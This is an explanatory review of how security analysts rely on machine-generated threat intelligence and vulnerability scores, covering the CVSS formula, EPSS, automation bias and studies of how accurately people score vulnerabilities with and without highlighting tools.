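# How security experts and novices rely on AI-generated threat intelligence and vulnerability assessments

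## What analysts read and how reliance on a machine is measured

AI-generated threat intelligence and vulnerability assessments are reports, scores and recommendations that software produces for people who defend computer networks. A language model, the kind of text-generating AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, may draft an incident summary or suggest how severe a software flaw is. Other machine-learning systems estimate how likely attackers are to use a flaw. A person usually still decides what to do with the output. Evidence is limited and uneven on how far people follow such output, whether they notice its errors, and whether experienced staff do better than newcomers.

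Many of these people work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's alerts and investigates incidents. SOCs commonly divide their analysts into tiers, though job descriptions vary between employers. Tier 1 analysts look at each alert, close the false alarms and pass the rest to Tier 2 analysts, who investigate them. Tier 3 analysts take the hardest cases and search for intrusions that set off no alert. van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, describe junior risk analysts as the ordinary members of Tier 1. They warn that Tier 3 analysts and threat intelligence specialists may think differently about the same material, so a finding about one tier may not hold for another.

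### Threat reports, advisories and CVE entries

Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers, their methods and current exploitation, gathered to inform defensive decisions. Threat reports present that evidence in prose or in a structured file, and analysts at security companies and government agencies write most of them. A prose report often covers who the attackers hit, which other attacks look related, and how the attack worked technically. The best-known shared vocabularies for structured reports are STIX, a language for describing attack patterns, campaigns and the links between them, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues (2024) note in *To Know What You Do Not Know* that neither STIX nor ATT&CK has a place for uncertainty. A writer who is only fairly sure that a certain group was responsible has to use words such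 as "likely". Research they review found that readers interpret such words differently even with definitions in front of them.

The same 2024 chapter describes how analysts assemble findings from machines and other analysts, often without access to the underlying data, and pass the result to people with even less access. Readers of threat reports were therefore taking a good deal on trust well before language models began to write any of them. To be actionable, information should be relevant, timely, accurate, complete and in a form that the recipient can take in. Accuracy alone is not enough. In one policing case, AI techniques predicted crime in Washington DC with high accuracy, but the predicted hot spots amounted to the whole downtown pedestrian area, which gave officers nothing to act on.

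A vulnerability is a flaw in the design, implementation or configuration of software that an attacker can exploit. A vulnerability advisory is a notice about one or more such flaws. It names the affected product, describes the problem and recommends a response, usually a patch. Software vendors issue advisories for their own products. National agencies also issue them, and some add a rating. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, for example, uses a matrix of likelihood and damage. According to van Gerwen and colleagues, Italy and China publish an overall risk level but not the individual ratings behind it.

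The CVE entry is shorter than either document. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number and a brief description. For example, CVE-2004-0230 is a flaw that lets an attacker make a service unavailable by sending a specially crafted packet over a network. The non-profit MITRE runs the programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. The entries come from CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations authorised to disclose vulnerabilities and assign them numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that there were 502 of these authorities and 327,000 records in spring 2026.

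A CVE entry may have no severity score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies every entry into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds scores and product data to some of them. Since 15 April 2026, it has added these automatically only to entries that meet set criteria. NIST attributes the change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026). The remaining entries stay in the database, labelled "Not Scheduled" (MeriTalk). For those, an analyst has to use the vendor's score if there is one, calculate one, or ask a machine for one.

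The number of entries added to the catalogue each year has kept rising, and reached 48,171 in 2025. In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, forecast 50,000 for the year, and in June it raised the forecast to about 66,000. *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) attributes most of the increase to AI tools that search for flaws on their own. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, far above the June forecast.

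Attackers never exploit most of these flaws. *Google: Vulnerability Disclosures Double to 10,000 per Month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 10,740 disclosures in August 2026 alone, but only 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first eight months of the year. An analyst with a list of new CVE entries has to decide which flaws to patch today, which can wait for scheduled maintenance, and which do not matter because the organisation does not run the product or does not expose it. An analyst with a threat report has to decide whether to search the network for traces of the attack, whether to block certain addresses, and whom to warn. In both cases, a machine's ranking or summary is attractive because the analyst cannot check everything.

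### How CVSS turns eight judgements into a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, scores the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 (2019), the base score describes the flaw itself, independent of any particular organisation. Temporal metrics can then adjust that score for facts that change over time, such as whether attack code is available, and environmental metrics can adjust it for where the software runs. FIRST's newer specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, replaces the temporal metrics with Threat metrics and adds a Supplemental group.

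The organisation that maintains the product, or a third party on its behalf, usually assigns the base score and often publishes no other score. The base score assumes a reasonable worst case, so FIRST tells users to supplement it with their own temporal and environmental scores.

Eight base metrics go into the score. The scorer picks one value for each, and the formula replaces each value with a fixed number.

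| Metric | What the scorer judges | Values and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From where an attacker can reach the flaw | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for low and high if scope changes) |
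| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something first | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can cross into parts of the system under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed; selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | Loss of secrecy of information | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | Loss of trustworthiness of information | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
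| Availability (A) | Loss of access to the affected component | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

When scope is unchanged, the calculation has four steps:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Roundup(the smaller of Impact + Exploitability and 10)

ISS is the impact sub-score. Roundup rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If Impact is zero, the whole score is zero. If scope is changed, Impact becomes 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, and the sum of Impact and Exploitability is multiplied by 1.08 and then capped at 10. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the NVD's page on the scoring, gives the same equations.

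A flaw scores 9.8 if an attacker can reach it over the network with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, and if it has unchanged scope and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. ISS is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.9148, so Impact is 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. Impact and Exploitability add up to 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8.

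If the attacker needs an ordinary user account, Privileges Required changes from None to Low, its constant falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and Exploitability drops to 2.835. The new sum is 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8. CVSS rates scores from 9.0 to 10.0 as Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, so one judgement about one metric has moved the flaw from Critical to High. An organisation that patches Critical flaws first would therefore patch this one later.

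The choice comes up often. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) counted the 73,446 CVE entries that had version 3.1 scores in the NVD in January 2021. The 9.8 combination above was the most frequent, with 9,979 entries, while the same combination with low privileges had 2,847.

A score also doesn't show the judgements that went into it. If the first flaw needed no account but needed a victim to click on something, user interaction would take the constant 0.62 and the score would again be 8.8, for a quite different kind of attack. How much a mistake changes the score also depends on the other metrics. For example, with changed scope, going from no privileges to low privileges lowers the score only from 10.0 to 9.9. For this reason, FIRST wants every published score to come with its vector, the string of letters that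 records all eight choices. An analyst who receives an 8.8 from a machine without the vector has little to check.

The constants come from expert opinion rather than data on attacks. FIRST's CVSS working group took a set of real vulnerabilities, described each with the metrics and assigned it a severity level. Hired mathematicians then fitted an equation to those judgments, and the group accepted deviations of up to half a point from the intended band. Mell and colleagues later asked members of the group to compare 66 metric combinations that covered 90% of scored CVE entries. They pooled the resulting 12 sets of rankings and looked for the scores closest to the official ones that fitted the pooled opinion. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This agreement is good, but it is with the experts who maintain the system, and it takes the eight metric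 values as given, although trained people do not always choose the same values.

### How EPSS differs

CVSS measures how bad exploitation of a flaw would be and how easy the flaw makes it, but not whether anyone will try. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity against a given vulnerability within the next 30 days, according to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the system. A flaw can therefore have a CVSS score of 9.8 and a very low EPSS probability without contradiction. The project began in 2019, while CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, was publicly criticising CVSS. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, says that the developers now have evidence of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month. Google's figure of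 141 is much lower, but it covers only vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited within the same eight months, whereas attackers go on using old flaws for years. A person can recompute a CVSS score by hand and dispute any of its eight inputs, but nobody outside the project can do that with EPSS, which has used hundreds of variables since its second version. Van Gerwen and colleagues call EPSS a black box because the analyst sees only a probability and must decide whether to trust it.

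### Automation bias, aversion and appropriate reliance

Reliance means acting on a machine's output, which is different from saying that one trusts the machine. An analyst may rate a tool as mediocre and still copy its scores at the end of a long shift. Van Gerwen and colleagues use a scheme from research on organisational trust that separates attitudes, such as believing the source is competent, from intentions, which include reliance. A questionnaire can record attitudes, but researchers have to look at decisions to observe reliance.

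Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. For example, a language model outputs "privileges required: none" for a flaw that needs an account, the analyst accepts it, and a High vulnerability enters the queue as Critical. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when an AI summary of the night's alerts leaves out a suspicious login and the analyst never opens the log. Errors of omission are harder to study because the researcher must know what the person would have found without the machine.

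Van Gerwen and colleagues list a related bias, a "false sense of validation", among those that researchers have examined in cybersecurity. With this bias, people who believe that a human has been in the loop act on less, and less complete, information. An analyst who accepts a machine's output without checking it can therefore lead the next reader to think it was checked.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight for the same reason. Experiments outside security have found both, and van Gerwen and colleagues observe that the direction often depends on what participants know about algorithms or the subject. Both tendencies are best tested by showing people identical advice under different labels. Neither is a mistake in itself, since a person with a strong aversion will do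 well if the tool is bad.

Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This is the standard that matters for security work, but studies often fail to measure it because they count how often people agree with the machine. An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two users see a tool's yes-or-no recommendations in the same 100 cases, such as whether a vulnerability needs an emergency patch. The tool is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20.

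| Invented example | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 75 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled (of 20) | 5 | 15 |
| Total agreement with the tool | 90 | 75 |
| Total correct decisions | 80 | 85 |

User B makes more correct decisions than User A, although A agrees with the tool more often and might seem the better user if reliance were measured by agreement. A is correct in 80 cases, the same as the tool, so the organisation would have done as well to let the tool decide alone. B is correct in 85. B rejects ten good recommendations and A only five, but B still does better overall because B catches 15 of the tool's 20 errors.

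Each wrong recommendation that a user follows adds one to the agreement count and subtracts one from the number of correct decisions. In this example, a user who agrees 75 times could be correct in as many as 95 cases if they follow only right recommendations, or as few as 55 if they follow all 20 wrong ones. A reader can therefore tell almost nothing from a 75% agreement rate alone about whether the user relied on the tool well.

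### What a study has to vary or record

To separate good reliance from bad, a study needs cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong, and the researchers must know which are which. With only one kind of case, a participant could score perfectly by always accepting or always rejecting the advice. Correct answers can be hard to establish in this field. For a CVSS score, the reference answer is the judgement of specialists. An EPSS probability can't be checked against a single flaw, because a vulnerability with a 5% chance of exploitation will sometimes be exploited, so researchers have to compare probabilities with outcomes over many flaws. With a threat report, researchers can plant a false statement and see who notices. However, participants who meet one wrong answer in five may become more watchful than they would be with a tool that fails once in a hundred times.

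The user's judgement without the tool matters just as much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that User A would have decided 88 of the 100 cases correctly alone. Getting 80 right with the tool is then a loss of eight. If A would have decided only 70 correctly alone, the same 80 is a gain of ten. The unaided judgement also shows how many mistakes the 15 wrong recommendations caused. If A would have made 12 of those mistakes anyway, the tool caused only three. Researchers can ask each participant for an answer before showing the advice, which gives a baseline for every case but may make people defend their first answer. They can instead randomly assign some participants to work without the tool, which avoids that problem but allows only a comparison of averages.

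Expertise in this setting has at least two parts: domain expertise, which is knowledge of security work, and knowledge of how a language model or prediction model goes wrong. A person may have a great deal of one and little of the other, as when someone trained in machine learning knows little about security work. A study that records only "experience" cannot show which of the two helped a participant spot an error. Years in the job are a rough measure even of domain expertise. Van Gerwen and colleagues explain in a 2024 chapter that intuitive expert judgement develops where the environment is regular enough to predict and people get the chance to learn its patterns. An analyst who closes alerts all day and seldom hears which closures were mistakes has little chance to learn them.

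## How accurately people score vulnerabilities without AI

An experiment in Italy measured how accurately people scored vulnerabilities without AI the first time they used version 3 of CVSS. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues first reported it in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) and published the full analysis in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (2020).

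### Education and experience among first-time scorers

The experiment had 73 participants. Thirty-five were master's students of computer science at the University of Trento with no security training. Nineteen were master's students at the University of Milan who already had a first degree in information security. The other 19 were professionals who had signed up for a CVSS course. They included security analysts, auditors and penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems. The professionals had a median of six years in security, and none had specialised in it at university.

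All three groups attended the same introductory lecture. Each participant then had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities, using only the CVE descriptions, a summary of the metrics and a scoring guide. Three minutes per vulnerability is tight but realistic, since members of FIRST's CVSS working group take two to five minutes with similar material.

Allodi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the value the working group had chosen. They left out Scope because the group's members found its value hard to identify and were debating whether to change the metric. After removing incomplete and invalid forms, they had 1,924 of the 2,190 assessments left, from 71 people.

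The error columns in the table show the average distance, in steps, from the working group's value, so answering High when the group chose None counts as two steps. The odds ratios compare security students and professionals with the computer science students, and are adjusted for the type of vulnerability, the scorer's confidence, and differences among individual scorers and among individual vulnerabilities. An asterisk marks a ratio whose confidence interval is entirely below 1.

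| Metric | Average error, computer science students | Average error, security students | Average error, professionals | Odds ratio, security students | Odds ratio, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.58* |
| Attack complexity | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.58* | 0.59* |
| Privileges required | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.72* |
| User interaction | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 1.05 | 0.36* |
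| Confidentiality | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.41* | 0.39* |
| Integrity | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.46* | 0.47* |
| Availability | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.36* | 0.34* |

Computer science students got attack complexity wrong 47% of the time and user interaction 45% of the time. These two metrics have only two possible values each, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, and the average error equals the share of wrong answers. For the other five metrics, the share of wrong answers is somewhat lower than the average error, because a few answers were two or more steps off.

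Allodi and colleagues describe people with security knowledge as 30% to 60% less likely to make an error. Those figures are reductions in the odds of error, which are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and the number of mistakes falls by less. For attack complexity, an odds ratio of 0.58 would lower an error rate of 47% to about 34%, close to the 35% that the security students reached.

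Students with security training outperformed those without it most on confidentiality, integrity and availability, where they had less than half the odds of error. The two groups did not differ in how accurately they scored user interaction. They came from different universities, so something other than the security courses may account for part of the gap.

The professionals, who had practical experience instead of a security degree, did about as well as the security students on every metric except user interaction, where they did better. One of the 30 flaws suggests why. An attacker could exploit a component of Microsoft Office through Internet Explorer, but only if the victim loaded a malicious web page. The description did not mention a victim, and only the professionals consistently realised that the attack needed one. Allodi and colleagues point out that organisations often receive phishing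 attacks that work this way. The description of another flaw, in Java, mentioned "remote attackers", which misled many students into choosing Network as the attack vector but did not mislead the professionals. The working group's value was Local, because the program has to load an image file on the victim's machine.

Practice may still add something beyond this. With 19 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The task was also new to everyone, and Allodi and colleagues (2018) cite research from other fields in which experts lost much of their advantage over novices when a problem was unfamiliar and their usual rules did not apply.

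Thirteen of the professionals answered a questionnaire about their background. Among them, each additional year in security was associated with 14% lower odds of error on user interaction and 20% lower odds on privileges required. Those who rated themselves above novice level in attack techniques had less than half the odds of error on attack vector and attack complexity. Self-rated knowledge of system security had no clear effect on any metric. These results are based on 357 assessments, but because only 13 people made them, one or two unusual participants could have produced the results.

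Job title is a weak predictor of how accurate any one score will be. Group, confidence and type of vulnerability together explained only 4% to 13% of the variation in errors, depending on the metric. Adding differences between individual people and individual vulnerabilities raised this to 19% to 41%. Some descriptions were harder to score from, and other researchers later tested which words in a description help people score accurately.

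Scorers' confidence was also a weak indicator of their accuracy. Computer science students said they were confident in 26% of their assessments, security students in 51% and professionals in 48%. Confident answers were more often right on confidentiality and integrity, but confidence had no clear relationship to accuracy on the other five metrics. A supervisor who rechecked only the assessments scorers felt unsure about would therefore miss many of the errors.

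Most errors were off by a single step, and Allodi and colleagues judged the resulting severity scores to be only marginally off. As an example, they printed one randomly chosen assessment from each group for a flaw in the Windows fax software. With unchanged scope, the working group's values give a score of 7.8. The security student got only privileges required wrong, which gives 7.3, and the professional got only user interaction wrong, which gives 8.4. Both scores are High, like the working group's. The computer science student said they were confident but got all seven metrics wrong, which gives 5.0, or Medium.

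### Where regular users disagree

Nobody in the Italian experiment had scored with version 3 before, so their errors might be due to inexperience. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. Half had used it for five years or more, and the median respondent scored ten vulnerabilities a week.

Each person scored four of eight flaws with version 3.1. Wunder and colleagues concentrated on three metrics that experienced users had told them often lead to arguments: attack vector, user interaction and scope. They took the correct values from FIRST's published examples, going by a similar flaw where necessary. The flaws in the analysis were of four common types:

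- In cross-site scripting, a website passes an attacker's code to a visitor's browser. In the reflected form the code is in a link that the victim has to click, and in the stored form it sits on the site and runs when someone visits the page.
- In SQL injection, the attacker slips commands to a database into ordinary input.
- In a drive-by download, the victim opens a file that contains malicious code. Both examples here, in Adobe Acrobat and Google Chrome, involved a crafted PDF.
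- In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker intercepts traffic between two parties, in this case a banking app and its server.

The counts come from *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, the data that Wunder and colleagues published alongside the article.

| Flaw and number of scorers | Metric | Correct value | Chose it | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (99) | Attack vector | Network | 70 | Local, 29 |
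| Acrobat (99) | Attack vector | Local | 59 | Network, 39 |
| Banking app (99) | Attack vector | Network | 66 | Adjacent network, 29 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting (97) | User interaction | Required | 73 | None, 24 |
| Stored cross-site scripting (97) | User interaction | Required | 57 | None, 40 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting (97) | Scope | Changed | 38 | Unchanged, 59 |
| Stored cross-site scripting (97) | Scope | Changed | 38 | Unchanged, 59 |
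| SQL injection (97) | Scope | Unchanged | 63 | Changed, 34 |
| Acrobat (99) | Scope | Unchanged | 60 | Changed, 39 |
| Chrome (99) | Scope | Unchanged | 62 | Changed, 37 |

Each person made five of these ten judgements. On average, those who scored the web flaws got 2.8 right and those who scored the other group got 3.2. Participants did worst on Scope. One wrote of the metric, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Slightly over 60% chose Unchanged for every flaw, whether or not that was correct, so most were wrong about both cross-site scripting flaws.

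Some of the official distinctions are hard to guess. The Chrome and Acrobat flaws both start with a malicious PDF, but in its examples FIRST scores the browser flaw as Network and the document reader flaw as Local. For stored cross-site scripting, FIRST counts a visit to the affected page as user interaction. A scorer could understand that attack and still choose None because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to do anything.

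People also disagreed on metrics outside the planned analysis, such as attack complexity, which Wunder and colleagues had left out because it depends heavily on context. For the Acrobat flaw, 51 people rated attack complexity Low and 48 rated it High. For the Chrome flaw, 43 rated it Low and 56 rated it High. FIRST rates it Low for both flaws in its examples.

These disagreements led to different final ratings. For reflected cross-site scripting, 3 of the 97 scorers arrived at a severity of None, 3 at Low, 49 at Medium, 31 at High and 11 at Critical. On these counts, two scorers picked at random would have agreed on the severity only 37% of the time. Across all eight flaws, this figure ranged from 32% to 51%.

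The lowest figure, 32%, is for a router that lacked a setting designed to protect login cookies from malicious scripts. An attacker would need another flaw to take advantage of this. Several participants said that such weaknesses should score zero or have no CVSS score at all. For a server that revealed its software version, one participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing Physical as the attack vector to force the score down to Low. When scorers choose metric values to reach a severity they already have in mind, those values no longer explain the score.

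These figures probably overstate how much people disagree about the vulnerabilities they ordinarily score, because Wunder and colleagues picked vulnerabilities and metrics that experts had already found troublesome. Participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas 107 of the 196 said that other people always or often review their scores at work.

### The same people nine months later

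Scorers who disagree with one another could still be consistent over time, if each had a settled interpretation of the metrics. To check this, Wunder and colleagues had 59 of their participants rescore two vulnerabilities nine months later, along with two from the other group's set as distractors.

| Flaw | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting (32 people) | 19 | 5 | 8 |
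| Revealed software version (32) | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Acrobat (27) | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie protection (27) | 12 | 8 | 7 |

The article reports that 68% of the participants changed at least one of the two severity ratings they repeated. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so people had not simply become stricter or more lenient between ratings.

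Wunder and colleagues chose stored cross-site scripting and Acrobat for the follow-up because scorers had disagreed about them more than about the similar flaws in the survey. The other two flaws were the contested weaknesses, so the 43% is not an estimate for vulnerabilities in general. A very small change in score, such as from 6.9 to 7.0, can also change the severity band. Even so, regular users were scoring identical text, and more than half of them gave the missing cookie protection a different severity the second time.

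In the main survey, neither years of using CVSS nor self-rated knowledge of its documentation predicted how many of the five judgements a person got right. This casts doubt on the benefit of experience found among the 13 Italian professionals, although the two studies measured different things and a score out of five is coarse. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered more of the seven questions about its rules. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation.

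Many users didn't know the rules, and about 30% had never consulted the documentation. When rating impact, 121 of the 196 said they consider a realistic scenario, but FIRST tells scorers to assume a reasonable worst case. Two competent people who differ on this will keep producing different scores, however carefully they read the vulnerability's description.

### Adjusting a score to a particular network

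Adapting a base score with the environmental metrics includes deciding how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter on the affected machine. *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* (Allodi, Biagioni and colleagues, 2017) tested this step with 29 master's students. They received the base metrics and had to work out the environmental ones for companies that must comply with PCI-DSS, the security standard for handling payment cards.

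The students found the guidelines significantly harder to apply to a segmented network, which keeps groups of systems apart, than to a flat one, both before and after the company had changed its network to meet the standard. The layout affected how accurately they scored flaws in systems but not flaws in applications. Segmentation is a common security measure, so the difficulty arises in networks whose owners have taken some care over security. The experiment included no professionals, and someone who knows their own company's network might do much better than a student reading about an unfamiliar one.

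### What an uncertain answer key does to later studies

If the specialists who supply the reference severity scores disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings, a score that differs from the official value is not always wrong. The Italian experiment has this problem too. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that security practitioners have criticised some of the working group's scores, but argue that industry and governments treat the group as authoritative and that no better benchmark exists.

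Suppose, hypothetically, that the official answer to a two-way choice is right 90% of the time. A perfect scorer would then be marked correct only 90% of the time. A scorer who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the official ones, would be marked correct 82% of the time (both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%). An AI that had learned to reproduce the official answers, errors included, would be marked correct every time. An expert who corrected one of its errors would be marked wrong, and a study of reliance would count the correction as a failure to follow good advice.

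Some official values are also conventions more than facts. A careful tester can determine from the software whether an attacker needs an account, but whether visiting a web page counts as user interaction depends on FIRST's rules. A language model that has learned those rules may answer questions about them more accurately than an analyst, even if it understands the flaw no better.

Errors in the answer key distort comparisons between groups less than they distort absolute accuracy figures, because everyone is scored against the same key. Random errors tend to shrink a real difference between groups and are unlikely to create one. But if one group knows the scoring conventions better, it will appear better at judging vulnerabilities in general. Researchers can reduce the problem by having several experts score each flaw independently and reporting how much they agree. They can also separately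 analyse the flaws whose answers are undisputed.

### Whether usefulness answers the objection

In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 157 of the 196 CVSS users (80%) agreed that it is helpful for assessing vulnerabilities, and 142 (72%) wanted to keep using it. However, 169 (86%) also agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them. In their comments, some valued CVSS as a shared way of telling customers how serious a problem is, and one liked its questions but not its scoring.

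The sample favours this view, because Wunder and colleagues admitted only people who currently use CVSS, which excluded anyone who had given it up in frustration. Still, the two opinions are compatible. A team can benefit from asking whether an attacker needs an account, even if its members would not all give the same score. A rough score may also be enough to separate a trivial flaw from a dangerous one.

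The defence is much weaker where a decision depends on the exact score. Allodi and colleagues mention that the payment card standard bars merchants from having vulnerabilities with a base score above 4, so a single disputed metric can decide whether a company complies. In Wunder's survey, 117 people said their workplace uses CVSS to prioritise vulnerabilities, and 108 said it mainly uses the base score without adapting it.

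## Highlighted keywords and language models as aids to severity scoring

People who score the same short vulnerability description often disagree, and many later change their own answers. Some researchers have therefore studied which words in a description lead to correct scores, so that software can highlight them. Others have had a language model choose the values from the description.

### Which words help a scorer

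Allodi, Banescu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS*, gave 67 software engineering students 90 minutes to score 16 vulnerabilities. All had attended a lecture on CVSS and received the public description of each vulnerability. The researchers randomly assigned what further text the students received from FIRST's CVSS working group. They then counted four kinds of keywords in the material and checked which kinds were associated with errors.

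The odds ratios below, calculated from the study's regression coefficients, show how the odds of an error change when the material contains one standard deviation more keywords of a given kind. The table omits effects that were not statistically significant, and an asterisk marks the weakly significant ones.

| Kind of information | Typical keywords | Fewer errors on | More errors on |
|---|---|---|---|
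| Attack | "man in the middle", "remote authenticated user" | Attack vector (0.57), attack complexity (0.76), confidentiality (0.73), integrity (0.82*) | |
| Vulnerability type | "buffer overflow", "cross-site scripting" | Attack complexity (0.72), privileges required (0.59), user interaction (0.57) | |
| Affected asset | "server", "operating system" | Availability (0.50) | Attack vector (1.47*) |
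| Known threat | "exploit", "proof-of-concept" | | Attack complexity (1.70), user interaction (1.64), confidentiality (1.38), availability (1.32) |

The last row is relevant to analysts who read threat intelligence while scoring. News that attackers already have a working exploit belongs in the temporal metrics, not the base score. Allodi and colleagues had expected such news to cause errors in scoring attack complexity, because an attack that someone has already carried out seems easy. A tool that shows exploitation news beside the scoring form could therefore make the base score less accurate, even though that news helps analysts decide what to patch first.

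This result is also better supported than some of the others, because known-threat keywords appeared only in the extra text, which varied at random between students. Keywords in the public descriptions varied only between flaws, so their apparent effects depend on just 16 flaws.

The length of the material had no significant effect on errors, but its content could help or mislead. For POODLE, a flaw in an old encryption protocol, the extra text explained that the victim must have visited a web server, and students who read it made fewer mistakes on user interaction. For a flaw in Cisco's network software, the extra text mentioned an "administrative interface". Students who read it made more mistakes on privileges required, probably because the phrase suggests that the attacker needs administrator rights, when an ordinary account was enough.

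### From useful words to a highlighting tool

In *VIET*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2023) built a program that finds severity-related phrases automatically. A general-purpose language tool had labelled the word "attacks" as a cause of death, so they first trained their own model on the vocabulary of 209,842 vulnerability descriptions. They then trained it to mark the relevant phrases, using 800 labelled descriptions.

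Their example is a flaw in Oracle's marketing software. The description mentions an "unauthenticated attacker with network access via HTTP", which points to Network for attack vector and None for privileges required. It also mentions interaction from "a person other than the attacker", so user interaction is Required, and possible effects on "additional products", so scope is Changed. The full set of values gives a score of 8.2. With the phrases marked, a scorer can find the evidence for each metric quickly but still has to choose the value.

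Zhang and colleagues measured how well the program found the phrases but did not test whether people scored more accurately when they saw the phrases.

*Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026), a paper from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, reports a controlled experiment with 389 participants from Amazon MTurk and Prolific, websites that pay people to complete surveys and small tasks. The tool highlighted keywords in each vulnerability's description while participants scored its severity.

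The tool did not consistently improve accuracy across levels of expertise. It did help with some types of vulnerability, such as out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes data outside its allocated memory. It also helped with the metrics for attack complexity, privileges required and scope. This is plausible because descriptions often indicate these metrics in phrases that a newcomer could miss, as in the Oracle example for scope and privileges. However, the experiment made many comparisons across eight metrics, several types of flaw and several levels of expertise, and some gains could be due to chance. Another study should replicate these gains before anyone relies on them.

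Two errors from the Italian experiment show the limits of highlighting. The Microsoft Office description did not mention the victim, so a tool would have had nothing about the victim to highlight. In the Java description, the word "remote" misled many students, and highlighting it would have drawn even more attention to it.

### When confidence rises and accuracy does not

*Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* also found that the tool can make users more confident. That would be welcome if the confidence came mainly with correct answers, but users who become equally confident in their mistakes have less reason to check the documentation or ask a colleague.

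In an invented example, a scorer makes 100 judgements without a tool, gets 30 wrong and marks 40 as doubtful. A colleague reviews the doubtful ones and finds 18 errors, so 12 remain. With the tool, the scorer still gets 30 wrong but marks only 20 as doubtful. If the colleague finds nine errors among those, 21 remain, although the scorer's accuracy hasn't changed.

Any team that sends only uncertain cases for review runs this risk. Highlighting may raise confidence especially easily because the marked words look like evidence, and finding evidence for an answer feels like checking it. To detect this harm, researchers have to ask people how confident they are in each answer and compare that with the answer's accuracy. A general question about confidence at the end would not show it.

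The tool may be more useful for training. Participants improved significantly on later tasks, which the paper attributes to learning, and it suggests using the tool to teach kinds of scoring that are hard to automate. Practice alone can also improve scores, so a training study would have to compare people who practised with and without highlights, then test both groups on new descriptions with no highlights. If the highlights had taught people what to look for, rather than just giving them marks to follow, the group that practised with them would still score better.

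### What crowd workers can show about practitioners

Recruiting online gave this experiment more than five times as many participants as the Italian one. A large sample helps detect modest effects and compare people with different backgrounds. It also suits questions about beginners, such as whether someone with little security knowledge can find the relevant words in a technical paragraph.

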